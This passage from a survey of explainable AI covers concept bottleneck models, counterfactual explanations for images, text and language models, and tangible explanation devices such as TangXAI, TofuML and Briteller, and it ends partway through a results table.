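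*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The paper keeps only 22 bird concepts and compares a model without leakage to one with 500 extra unnamed values alongside the concepts. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the other, and correcting its concepts still improved its accuracy. The corrections worked because training penalized the model for wrong labels after every concept had been set to its true value. Without that penalty, similar models hardly responded to corrections.

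Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five values with the most weight for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two leak-free models with different random starts. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly. But its 26 points of extra accuracy come from information outside the 22 concepts, and 500 small weights can matter a lot together without any reaching the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but points out that the leak-free model's explanations are incomplete too, and that it is wrong about half the birds. The leaky model is clearly better for a user who mainly wants to correct mistakes, but an auditor who needs to know everything behind a decision can't rely on its list of concepts.

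A model may predict a concept accurately from the wrong evidence. The low figures in the last column partly reflect how small some of the parts are, and a different attribution method raised the range for birds to 53–68%. But Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on artificial images in which one attribute had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and registered the old one as absent 50–61% of the time. This is probably because they identify the species and then predict its usual attributes. The way the bird data is prepared encourages this. Koh and colleagues, for instance, gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a model could learn to predict black wings for crows without using the part of the image that shows the wings.

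### Concepts without human labels

Koh and colleagues' design needs people to label every training image with every concept. Newer "label-free" bottleneck models instead get their labels from a vision-language model, which scores how well a phrase matches a picture. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes these labels as noisy and often only partly available.

Language models can also write the list of concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that such lists usually ignore the training data and the image network, so they may contain concepts that the network can hardly distinguish. It instead extracts candidate concepts from the network with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once. A language model that can process images then names each candidate from the pictures that activate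 it most. The method drops low-scoring candidates, and its scoring penalises shortcuts, such as concepts that describe the background. Penalising shortcuts makes sense when building a new classifier, but anyone auditing an existing one would want to see them.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use no fixed list of concepts in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. A model writes a caption for each image, and a classifier trained only on the captions predicts the label with competitive accuracy. They call the design leakage-free by construction because no visual feature can bypass the text. But a classifier could still learn from accidental habits of wording that correlate with a class, so Mahinpei and colleagues' results with digits are a reason for some caution.

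When the concepts come from the network, the main risk is that a concept's name is wrong. Alshami and colleagues tested whether each discovered concept had a single meaning. They found several meanings per concept for every method when they used a language model's descriptions of the image regions, but mostly single meanings when they used their own measure, which groups the regions by visual similarity. Their measure agrees better with earlier user studies, but anyone relying on a concept's name should still look at the images behind it.

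### Counterfactuals made of concept edits

A counterfactual can also be expressed as a change in concepts. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) start with images whose contents people have already labelled and look for the smallest change in the labels that goes with a different prediction. They need only outputs from the classifier.

A knowledge graph that links each concept to more general ones determines the size of a change. (CPATH used such a graph to choose which features to shuffle.) In one example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. The distance between two concepts is the number of links on the shortest route between them. Cat to dog is 2, through "mammal", and cat to ant is 4. The size of an addition or deletion is the concept's distance from the top of the graph, which lies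 one link above "animal", so deleting a cat counts as 3 and deleting an insect counts as 2.

To turn the set {cat, insect} into {animal}, there are two options:

- Replace the cat with an animal (2) and delete the insect (2), for a total of 4.
- Delete the cat (3) and replace the insect with an animal (1), also for a total of 4.

The distance between the sets is the lowest total, 4. The structure of the graph affects the result, as the units do in Wachter and colleagues' distance. If someone added "feline" between cat and mammal and "canine" between dog and mammal, the distance from cat to dog would double to 4, though the animals would be no less alike. Users can weight the links to adjust for this.

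The method then searches for a route through real images, as FACE does. Each link is weighted by the concept distance divided by the change in the classifier's output, which steers the search toward small edits with large effects. In one example, the route from a photo labelled "bedroom" to one labelled "playhouse" was a single edit, adding a child. The "playhouse" photo also showed a bedroom, so the explanation exposed a probable mistake in the classifier. Adding a cat to another bedroom led to "veterinarian's office".

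Counting the edits over many images gives a global explanation. Filandrianos and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained on images in which the large cube of one class was always grey, and "grey" and "large grey cube" were among the most frequent additions. For "computer room", the edits often added people but never computers. The researchers checked the images and found that most with that label showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories, with no computers.

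The method can only find differences that someone has labelled. The two bedroom photos may also differ in lighting, furniture or wall colour, and any of these could be why the model predicted "playhouse". Testing whether the child made the difference would require adding a child to the first photo and changing nothing else, which is the aim of generated image counterfactuals.

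## Can counterfactuals explain image and language models?

One could in principle use Wachter and colleagues' objective to edit the bedroom photo until the classifier labels it a playhouse, treating each pixel value as a feature, but in practice this produces noise.

### Why direct pixel edits turn into noise

Suppose a classifier takes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and raising one of them by a full unit changes the score by an average of 0.001. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that moves the score toward the other decision changes the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.5. That may be enough to flip the decision, and nobody would notice the change. Its squared distance from the original image is about 15, compared with about 1,350 for repainting a tenth of the picture with an average change of 0.3 per number. The search looks for the smallest distance, so it selects the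 invisible change, which is an adversarial example.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes a smile classifier known to rely partly on arched eyebrows. Wachter's method flipped its prediction by adding many small swirls to the face. The arch of the eyebrows did not noticeably change, so the counterfactual showed no sign of the bias.

### Diffusion as a filter

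The usual remedy is a second model, a generator, that has learned what real photos look like. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. For a photo of someone who isn't smiling, their method, ACE, works like this:

1. Make a working copy of the photo, mix in some random noise, and let the diffusion model remove it.
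2. Give the cleaned image to the classifier and compute a loss. The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident of a smile, and rises as the copy moves away from the original.
3. Follow the slope of the loss back through the denoising to the pixels of the copy, and adjust them slightly. Repeat the first three steps 50 times.
4. Compare the result with the original and mark the regions that changed most.
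5. Restore the original everywhere else, and let the diffusion model redraw the marked regions so that they blend in.

Adding noise removes fine detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with detail typical of real photos. The first step therefore removes faint pixel patterns but keeps larger changes such as a wider mouth. ACE adds only a little noise, using 5 noising steps out of a possible 50, so the face stays recognisable. It includes the last two steps because denoising can also change features unrelated to the smile, such as the hairstyle.

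The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the averages and spreads of the features that a pretrained image network extracts from the counterfactuals and from a set of real photos, and lower is better. With a single feature, FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. *CounterFlow* (2026) notes that FID is higher when the real photos are from a single class instead of the full test set, so scores from different experiments may not be comparable.

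FID also scores counterfactuals too favorably, because most of their pixels come from the photos they are compared with. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore proposed sFID, which compares counterfactuals made from one half of the photos with the photos in the other half. The table gives results that Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *FiRe* for adding or removing a smile in celebrity photos. DiME is an older diffusion method.

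| Method | Flip rate, small photos (%) | FID | sFID | Flip rate, larger photos (%) | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2 | 3.17 | 4.89 | 97.0 | 18.10 | 27.7 |
| ACE | 97.6 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 95.0 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| FiRe | 100.0 | 0.69 | 3.14 | 99.9 | 1.98 | 17.9 |

On the larger photos, ACE scores almost six times better than DiME for realism by FID, but only about a quarter better by sFID. These ACE figures are for the version that adds up absolute changes. Zeng and colleagues list a flip rate of only 84.3% on the small photos for the version that uses straight-line distance, although Jeanneret and colleagues report at least 95% for all versions.

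FiRe adds noise once, then revises the noisy image up to 15 times at the same noise level. It edits only the region the classifier is most sensitive to, and stops when the classifier's confidence in the target reaches 85%. Without early stopping, the flip rate on the larger photos stayed at 99.9%, but FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47.

A realistic image can still flip a classifier's prediction through a quirk that has little to do with the classifier's general behaviour. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) checked for this by training a copy of the classifier, from different starting weights, to imitate the original. They counted a counterfactual as adversarial if it flipped only the original's prediction. For an ordinary smile classifier, 98% of ACE's flips and 91% of DiME's also worked on the copy. They then trained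 a classifier on photos in which a copyright tag in the corner tended to go with a smile. DiME flipped the prediction for 88.5% of these photos, but only 12.4% of those flips also worked on its copy, or about 11% of all the photos. ACE flipped 34%, and 56% of those flips also worked on the copy.

The researchers' own method, SCE, flipped 94%, and every flip worked on the copy. This test favours SCE, because SCE searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier. Better evidence comes from using the counterfactuals to repair the classifier. A simulated user with perfect knowledge labelled them, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the labelled counterfactuals. Retraining removed 70% of the classifier's errors with SCE's counterfactuals, 38% with ACE's and 3% with DiME's.

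### Paths through a generator's latent space

Some generators represent each image or record as a short list of numbers, called its latent code, which a decoder turns back into data. A counterfactual method can change this code step by step until the classifier's decision flips. Decoding every step gives a path, such as a series of faces with a gradually widening smile.

The trouble is that codes between two real cases may not correspond to anything real. If all the data lie on a ring, the straight line between two opposite points passes through the empty middle, where the decoder has had no training and has to guess. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, address this by changing how the method measures distance in the latent space. At each code z, they compute a matrix

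M(z) = J_μ(z)ᵀ J_μ(z) + J_σ(z)ᵀ J_σ(z)

J_μ measures how fast the decoded output changes with each number in the code, and J_σ does the same for the decoder's uncertainty. The decoder is designed so that its uncertainty rises sharply away from the training data, which makes a step in that direction count as long. A measure of distance that varies from place to place is called a Riemannian metric.

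The method multiplies the slope of the loss by the inverse of M before taking a step of fixed size. Suppose the code has two numbers and the slope is (1, 1), so an ordinary step would change both equally. If the second direction leads towards a gap in the data, M might have 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A unit step in the second direction then counts as three units long, and the adjusted slope is (1, 1/9). The path moves nine times as far in the first direction as in the second, which bends it around the gap. On an artificial surface with a hole in the middle, the Riemannian steps went around the hole, while ordinary steps went through it.

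Pegios and colleagues also ran tests on two tabular datasets about people, using codes of only five numbers. The datasets were Adult, which is census data, and Give Me Some Credit. For Adult, the aim was to get a prediction of high income. The table shows results after 100 steps. The "penalised" method takes ordinary steps but adds a penalty for moving away from the original case.

| Data | Steps | Distance to nearest training case | Total change | Flip rate (%) |
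|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.33 | 3.37 | 99 |
| Adult | Penalised | 0.13 | 1.72 | 99 |
| Adult | Riemannian | 0.06 | 1.44 | 96 |
| Credit | Ordinary | 0.026 | 1.79 | 100 |
| Credit | Penalised | 0.025 | 1.43 | 97 |
| Credit | Riemannian | 0.021 | 1.52 | 92 |

The benefit is clear on the census data, but on the credit data the Riemannian steps ended only slightly closer to real cases and failed more often. The simple penalty also produced smaller changes there. The distances cover only successful counterfactuals, which may favour a method that fails on the harder cases.

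A second version of the metric also uses the classifier's internal representation, so that distances grow near the decision boundary. It performed about the same as the first on the census data. It's not clear how well either version would work on photos, because existing ways of estimating the decoder's uncertainty work only with short codes. Pegios and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work.

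### The classifier's rule or the generator's habits?

An edited image that changes the classifier's prediction is a true counterfactual, but it may differ from the original in several ways, some of them introduced by the generator. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that different generators can reproduce the same collection of images perfectly and still give different counterfactuals. For example, when used to make a young man look older, one generator might turn his hair grey while another leaves it unchanged. A viewer can't tell whether the classifier associates grey hair with age or only the generator does.

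*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) tests two methods on adding beards to photos of women, a combination that hardly occurs in the celebrity photos used for training. L-DVCE, which is steered by an external classifier, succeeded 75% of the time, though often with visible artefacts. The paper's own method, C-VCE, has a concept bottleneck inside the generator and succeeded 1% of the time, because it follows the correlations in its training photos. When used to make women look male, C-VCE removed makeup but kept long hair, since the data include men with long hair.

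This keeps the images plausible, which Oueslati and colleagues regard as an advantage, but it is a serious drawback for an audit. If a classifier handles images of bearded women strangely, C-VCE will almost never produce an image that shows the problem.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object more generally to explaining one black box with another, and their method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses no generator. Suppose a classifier finds no tumour in a brain scan. The method looks up the most similar scan in which the classifier did find one, along with a minimal set of pixels that was enough for that result. (An earlier step finds this set by covering parts of the scan and querying the classifier again.) The method then takes a small rectangle in the first scan and gradually moves its pixel values towards those in the set. If the prediction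 doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle.

This method changed predictions on brain scans and photos of skin lesions while staying closer to the originals than generator-based methods did. The altered image need not look like it contains a real tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because an auditor should know if a harmless-looking patch makes the classifier report a tumour. A doctor who wants to know which signs of disease the classifier relies on would learn less from such a patch.

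Another approach keeps the generator but lets it change only a region of the image chosen in advance. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) take this approach in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, warning that unrestricted edits invite confirmation bias, since viewers may attribute the new prediction to whichever change they expected to matter. If only the mouth can change and the prediction flips, changing the mouth was enough to flip it.

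Regions can't separate properties that overlap, such as hair colour and apparent gender. In the celebrity photos, blond hair tends to go with being female and wearing heavy makeup, so making someone less blond may also make them look more male. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, which changes one component of the image's internal representation at a time, decodes the result and checks whether it changes the real classifier's prediction.

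When DiDAE was applied to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, it showed that railway tracks and graffiti could flip the decision, as could features of the cars themselves. There were 40 confirmed flips for tracks. The component behind these flips had been automatically labeled "tracks", but comparing the images before and after each edit showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, not rails elsewhere in the picture. Retraining the classifier to ignore this cue raised its average accuracy across groups of images with and without the cue from 96.4% to 97.2%.

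Any of these methods can make more than one visible change. An auditor can then undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier, just as a lender can test a single feature.

### Minimal edits to text

With text, a counterfactual is an edited passage that gets a different label. If a classifier labels the film review "A terrible film with a clever ending" as negative, swapping "terrible" for "great" would probably change the label to positive. Search methods typically replace keywords and query the classifier after each replacement. Other methods have a separate language model write candidate edits.

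Three scores cover most of what matters:

- The flip rate is the share of texts for which the edit produces the desired label.
- Minimality is usually the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. Replacing one word in seven scores 0.14.
- Fluency is how natural the edited text is, often measured by how probable a language model finds it.

Each score detects a different kind of failure. "I loved every minute" is fluent and flips the label, but it replaces the entire review, so it doesn't show which word mattered. "A terribly film with a clever ending" changes one word and might flip a fragile classifier, but it isn't grammatical English. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) points out that even a small, fluent edit can alter the meaning drastically. Adding "not" to a sentence can do this,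 for example.

It is also hard to prove that an edit is the smallest possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 350,000 ways to replace one word of the seven-word review and more than 50 billion ways to replace two. Counting edited words ignores how much each replacement changes the meaning, so some researchers compare numerical representations of the original and edited texts instead.

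### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

The same search works on a large language model. The user changes the input, submits it in a new conversation and sees whether the answer changes. The user can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. The reply may look identical to a counterfactual found by searching, but it is only the model's untested prediction about its own behaviour.

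Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such predictions on seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models judged whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had two to four features, described in text. The researchers first had each model judge every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answers switched. They then asked the model to revise each case so that it would give the opposite answer, and gave it the revised case in a new conversation.

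The models were asked either for any counterfactual or for the smallest change that would work. Distance was measured by Gower's method, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages over the features. The excess distance is how much further a successful counterfactual is from the original input than the nearest one that works, where 1 is the full width of the dataset. These results are for o3, the most capable of the seven models.

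| Task | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exact minimum found, any change (%) | Exact minimum found, smallest change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4 | 26 |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0 | 24 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 18 |

When any change was allowed, o3's counterfactuals flipped its answer every time, but they were often useless. To make a house expensive, o3 gave it the maximum size and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, o3 usually changed too little, and only about 40% of its counterfactuals worked. The other models had the same problem. On the income task, asking for the smallest change lowered the average success rate across all seven models from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

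For the refused loan applicant, the first kind of answer might be "with an income of 200,000 and savings of 100,000, I would have approved you", which is true but unhelpful. The second might be "with savings of 3,500", but if the applicant saved that much and applied again, they would still be refused.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of these failures. Random variation in the answers wasn't the main cause, since 91% of Llama's failed counterfactuals on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't either, at least for the reasoning models, because o3 always correctly identified which of four cases was closest to a given one. In 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read, one of the DeepSeek models compared distances correctly but never checked whether its own answer would change, and it often wrote as if some other model were making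 the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, are more pessimistic about counterfactuals in general. They found that models sometimes had difficulty producing any, and that a model's later prediction often did not match the counterfactual it had given. Mayne and colleagues' tasks were easier in one respect, because the models had access to the range of every feature and could always choose an extreme value, whereas free text has no such obvious choice.

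All the models Mayne and colleagues tested are now well behind the best ones. But neither general ability nor longer reasoning clearly helped in their experiment, so we can't assume that a stronger model could identify its own decision boundaries. Checking takes little effort, though. A user could take an exaggerated counterfactual that works and trim it, as CFNOW does, querying the model in a new conversation each time. In the loan example, that would bring the savings down to 5,000. A model that can run a fresh copy of itself could do the same before it answers.

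### Can people predict the model's other answers?

Language models more often explain their answers with reasons than with counterfactuals. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes testing these explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how well they let people predict the model's answers to altered inputs. The altered inputs are the counterfactuals, so the explanation itself can take any form.

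A person reads the input, the model's answer and its explanation. They then see altered inputs and predict the model's answer to each, or say that the explanation doesn't let them tell. A good explanation has high generality, meaning it applies widely beyond the original input, and high precision, meaning the predictions it leads to are often right.

Suppose a language model applies the lender's formula and gives the applicant one of these explanations:

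- "I refuse anyone with a missed payment." This is general, because it leads to a prediction for every applicant who has missed a payment. It is also imprecise. Someone with an income of 80,000, savings of 3,000 and one missed payment would score 16 and get the loan.
- "I refuse people with an income of 40,000, savings of 3,000 and one missed payment." This is perfectly precise, but it applies only to people with identical figures.
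- "With your income and payment record, I refuse anyone with savings below 5,000." This is precise and covers many more cases.

Precision can be high even when the explanation contributes nothing. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares feature attributions put into words with reasons that models write themselves, therefore measures the predictions twice. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question about the same passage, and then sees the explanation as well. If accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, the explanation adds 4 percentage points.

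The same test would expose both failures that Mayne and colleagues found. An applicant who believes that savings of 3,500 are enough will wrongly predict approval for savings from 3,500 up to 5,000. An applicant who is told only that an income of 200,000 and savings of 100,000 would have worked can predict the result for very rich applicants, but could probably have done that without the explanation.

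## What is tangible explainable AI, and does a physical explanation help?

The explanations so far have been text, numbers or pictures. A tangible explanation is one people can touch, move or feel. For the refused loan applicant, it could be three wooden blocks whose lengths match the attribution scores, or a dial the applicant turns until a light goes green. Researchers have proposed many such objects but built only a few and tested even fewer.

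### From tangible interfaces to graspable AI

One of the two roots of tangible explainable AI is the tangible user interface, which Hiroshi Ishii and Brygg Ullmer made popular in 1997. It lets people operate a computer by handling ordinary objects instead of clicking on a screen. A famous example is the marble answering machine, which releases a marble for each phone message and plays the message when the owner puts the marble in a tray.

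The other root is data physicalisation, which means giving data a physical form, such as a bar chart made of wood. Jansen, Dragicevic and Fekete (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Physical Visualizations*, ran the first experiment to compare physical charts with charts on a screen. *Re-Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations* reports that participants answered simple questions about country statistics using 3D bar charts, with an ordinary 2D chart on a screen as a control. They were accurate with every version, so the main difference was speed. According to Aviz's *Additional Material for 'Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations'*, people took 18% less time with the physical chart than with the same 3D chart on a screen. They were fastest with the 2D screen chart, which took 38% less time than the physical one.

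Jansen and colleagues think the physical chart beat the on-screen 3D chart partly because people could touch it. That advantage may not carry over to attribution scores. The loan applicant's three scores fit in a single row of bars, so the natural comparison for the wooden blocks is the flat chart, which was the fastest of all.

Other comparisons are more favorable to physical objects. *Investigating the Effect of Operation Mode and Manifestation on Physicalizations* (2024) describes a comparison in which people interacted faster with a physical model of blood flow than with a screen version. *A Comparative Study of Table Sized Physicalization and Digital Visualization* (2024) found that a table-sized physical display improved immediate comprehension, memory and usability. However, none of these displays explained an AI model, and reading data off a chart is easier than working out why a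 model refused someone.

In *From "Explainable AI" to "Graspable AI"*, Ghajargar, Bardzell and colleagues (2021) brought the two traditions to explainable AI. They chose the word "graspable" because people grasp both objects and ideas. The paper proposes a conference workshop, so it contains questions rather than results. They ask what physical form a model could take, how that form should change as the model learns, and whether designers could deliberately make an object hard to handle because the model is hard to understand. The last idea is unusual in a field that mostly tries to make things easier, and it would discourage users from assuming that a simple object stands for a simple model.

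In *Graspable AI*, written for a second workshop, Ghajargar, Bardzell and colleagues (2022) argued that AI should be explained through physical form as well as speech and pictures, since people differ in what they prefer. In *Making AI Understandable by Making it Tangible*, Ghajargar and Bardzell (2022) gave design researchers a set of concept cards to help them come up with such forms. The participants still found the task "too abstract", but the exercise got them to think beyond AI in human shape.

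### The TangXAI framework

The most systematic proposal is TangXAI, the framework that Colley and colleagues published in 2022. They took four approaches to explanation from a review by Belle and Papantonis, and combined them with themes from a framework for tangible interaction by Hornecker and Buur. Hornecker and Buur have four themes, but TangXAI starts with the two that seemed most basic:

- Expressive representation is what an object conveys through its material, shape or display.
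- Tangible manipulation is what a user does by moving an object that is linked to a computer.

The other two, which concern how people move through a space and how a space shapes what they do together, usually build on these.

Colley and colleagues illustrate the four approaches with a model that predicts whether someone has diabetes from factors such as age and body mass index.

| Approach | An object that displays the explanation | An object the user moves | Diabetes example |
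|---|---|---|---|
| Feature relevance | Objects sized by each feature's score | Sliders with more friction on important features | Physical bar chart |
| Local explanations | None suggested | A token that turns, or buttons that remove training cases | Interactive tabletop |
| Simplified rules | A textured surface with a path through a decision tree | A variation on the marble answering machine | Playing cards that a computer can recognise |
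| Visual explanations | A physical chart of the model's output | The same chart, if its bars respond to touch | Sandbox with coloured light |

The second row uses "local" more narrowly than usual. The loan applicant's attribution scores are also a local explanation, because they concern one decision, but the framework classifies them as feature relevance and reserves the second row for counterfactuals and similar methods. The buttons in that row would let a user remove cases from the training data to see whether the decision changes. Each removal would require retraining the model or estimating the effect.

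For simplified rules, the designer fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs. Players could then work through the tree using cards with questions such as whether the patient's body mass index is above 30. For the last row, the designer varies one feature, holds the others fixed, and plots the output. With age as the feature, this gives one curve per patient, and the average of these curves is called the partial dependence. In the sandbox, the height of the sand could represent the predicted risk at each age, and a projector could colour the sand by height.

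The sandbox shows how an appealing object can confuse people. In existing sandboxes of this kind, people learn about landscapes by reshaping the sand, and the colours change to match. If the sand represents a model's predictions, a user who flattens a hill changes the picture but not the model. The designer would have to prevent this or give the gesture a meaning, such as a request to see what data would have produced a flatter curve.

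Only the first of the four approaches is feature attribution. Making an explanation physical changes its medium but may leave its format the same, so the wooden blocks have every weakness of the scores they represent.

### A stiff slider and a turning token

The sliders with friction are both an explanation and a way to enter data. The applicant would have one slider each for income, savings and missed payments, and a motor or brake could adjust the resistance as the inputs changed.

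Suppose the slider's resistance depends on the size of the attribution score but not its sign. Savings of 3,000 have a score of −1 because they are 1,000 below average. As the applicant pushes the slider towards 4,000, the score rises to 0 and the slider loosens. Beyond 4,000 the slider stiffens again, and at 5,000 the score is +1. The slider feels equally stiff at 3,000, where the lender refuses the applicant, and at 5,000, where it approves them.

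The resistance could instead follow the weights in the formula, which are 2 for income, 1 for savings and 3 for missed payments. It would then stay constant but depend on the units. If savings were measured in tens of thousands, like income, the weight on savings would be 10, and the loosest slider would become the stiffest.

People may also misread a stiff slider as a sign that the feature is hard to change in real life. That is true of the missed payment, which is in the past, but the friction doesn't measure how hard a feature is to change.

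A small notch in the savings slider at 5,000 would be more useful to the applicant. They would feel a click at the point where the decision changes, so the same slider would now give them a counterfactual.

Similarly, the user turns the token, called a "phicon" (short for physical icon), to move an input across the decision boundary. Suppose each click of the savings token adds 500 and a lamp turns from red to green when the score reaches 10. Four clicks raise the applicant's savings from 3,000 to 5,000, and the lamp turns green. If the user first turns an income token to add 5,000 to the applicant's income, two clicks of the savings token are enough.

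The token lets the applicant choose what to change, unlike a letter with one counterfactual. It also queries the model at the exact inputs in question, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. However, the lender would have to let applicants query its model freely, which would soon reveal a formula this simple.

### Explanation or remote control?

The framework was entirely on paper until Colley, Kalving and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tangible Explainable AI (TangXAI)*, tried two of its approaches on users. Väänänen, Colley and Häkkilä summarised the study in a workshop paper the following year. It had five sessions with two participants each, and the participants thought aloud while they used two mock-ups:

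- For a system that recommends recipes, Lego blocks represented the two factors that had counted most, such as preparation time and cost. This was the feature-relevance approach.
- For a system that recommends jogging routes, participants moved a puck to see how two inputs affected the recommendation. This was the local-explanation approach.

Neither mock-up used AI. The moderator simulated it by following a set of rules, a method known as Wizard of Oz.

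Several participants didn't realise they were looking at an explanation. One took the Lego interface for a refined search tool that narrowed dinners by price and preparation time. The researchers added a picture of an Amazon Alexa device to show that the recommendation came from somewhere else. Participants liked the blocks and found them easier to understand than the puck, but still tended to treat them as a way to select recipes.

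The confusion is understandable, particularly with the puck, because moving it changes the jogging route, just as a control would. A loan applicant who pushes a savings slider to 5,000 and sees a green light might likewise think they have submitted a better application. In *Briteller*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with an earlier tangible device for movie recommendations. Its users valued the control it gave them, but many saw it as a remote control that didn't make the system any more transparent.

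The interfaces were slow to use, and Väänänen and colleagues think this made people reflect more, which might help them understand the model. They add that slowness is a drawback when people need a quick answer. The study had ten participants, no screen version and no test of what people had learned, so it can't establish whether the extra reflection helped them. It is much better evidence of the confusion, because a few puzzled users are enough to show a designer that something is wrong.

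The 2024 workshop paper also lists five ways in which tangible explanations could adapt to people: by making AI accessible to users with disabilities, by suiting different cultures, ages and levels of education, by fitting the setting, by drawing on bodily movement, and by letting several people explore a model together. To produce these themes, Väänänen and colleagues gave ChatGPT four prompts, one of which included their own framework paper. They got 29 overlapping suggestions, which Väänänen merged, rephrased and cut to five. They disclose this and present the themes as a starting point for discussion, so the themes should not be cited as findings about what users need.

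### TofuML: a device against a screen

The fairest comparison between an object and a screen comes from a device that teaches people how machine learning works. In *TofuML*, Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) built a small cube on wheels that learns to respond to sounds. It sits on a paper mat with six areas, one for each action, such as "go forward" or "shake". The user puts the cube on an area and records a sound, repeats this for other actions, and presses a button to train the model. If the user recorded a clap for "go forward", the cube should now go forward when someone claps.

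Kawabe and colleagues also made a web version with the same model, in which users clicked on buttons instead of moving the cube, and the chosen action lit up on the screen. Nineteen people aged 19 to 53, twelve of whom had never studied or developed AI, used both versions for 10 to 15 minutes each. About half started with the cube and the rest with the web version. Participants then compared the two on a scale from −2 (strongly favouring the screen) to +2 (strongly favouring the cube).

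| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Pleasure in watching the output | 1.89 |
| Sense of achievement when the model works | 1.79 |
| Overall enjoyment | 1.26 |
| Attractive design | 1.21 |
| Enjoyment of trial and error | 0.79 |
| Contribution to learning about AI | 0.79 |
| Enjoyment of recording | 0.68 |
| Ease of use | −0.11 |

People clearly enjoyed the cube more. Some of the gap probably comes from the design of the web version, where one participant complained that nothing shook when they chose "shake". Kawabe and colleagues note that they could have shown a moving virtual cube on the screen, which might have changed the results.

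The score of 0.79 for learning means that participants thought the cube taught them more. The experiment didn't measure what they knew afterwards or how well their models worked, because each participant had chosen a different task.

A second study gives some idea of what people learned, though it had no screen version for comparison. Forty-one visitors to a science museum, aged 2 to 53, played with the cube for 18 minutes on average. Several learned something real about machine learning, working out that more and cleaner recordings made the cube more accurate. Others trained it on sounds it could hardly distinguish. One person recorded "go" for forwards and "come back" for backwards in the same voice, and another used maracas shaken hard and then softly. One visitor wrote, "I did not really understand how the AI works".

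Kawabe and colleagues conclude that the cube was more of a black box than the web page, which showed the number of recordings and the probability of every action together. The cube had only a tiny display. They suggest using a physical device to interest people and a screen once people want to understand or solve something. They also consider adding LIME to the cube, which means the device might need an attribution method to explain it.

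### Briteller: a recommender made of light

Zhou and colleagues did test understanding. Their device, Briteller, teaches children how a recommender system can match a person with a snack. The system scores the person on how much they like sugar, salt and fat, and the snack on how much of each it contains, from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two scores for each ingredient and adds the results, an operation called the dot product.

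Briteller does this with three flashlights, one for each ingredient. Each beam passes through two sets of polarising film, one for the person and one for the snack. Turning a knob sets the fraction of light that gets through, so the two sets multiply the two numbers. A lens then adds the three beams by merging them into one dot. A brighter dot means a stronger recommendation.

If a child rates sugar 1, salt 0.5 and fat 0, a chocolate bar with 0.8 sugar, 0.2 salt and 0.6 fat gives products of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so the dot has a brightness of 0.9 out of a possible 3. The dot turns strongly red if the child holds a red filter in front of the sugar beam. The filter has no effect in front of the fat beam because no light is getting through. The filter is a physical form of feature attribution that is exact for this model.

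Ten children aged 11 and 12 used Briteller in pairs for about an hour, including a written test before and after. A second group of ten, aged 11 to 16 and mostly Black or African American, used it with a tablet that added numbers, visible beams and pictures of the recommended food. The table gives average scores from 0 to 3.

| What the question tested | Light only, before | Light only, after | With tablet, before | With tablet, after |
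|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the system describes a person | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
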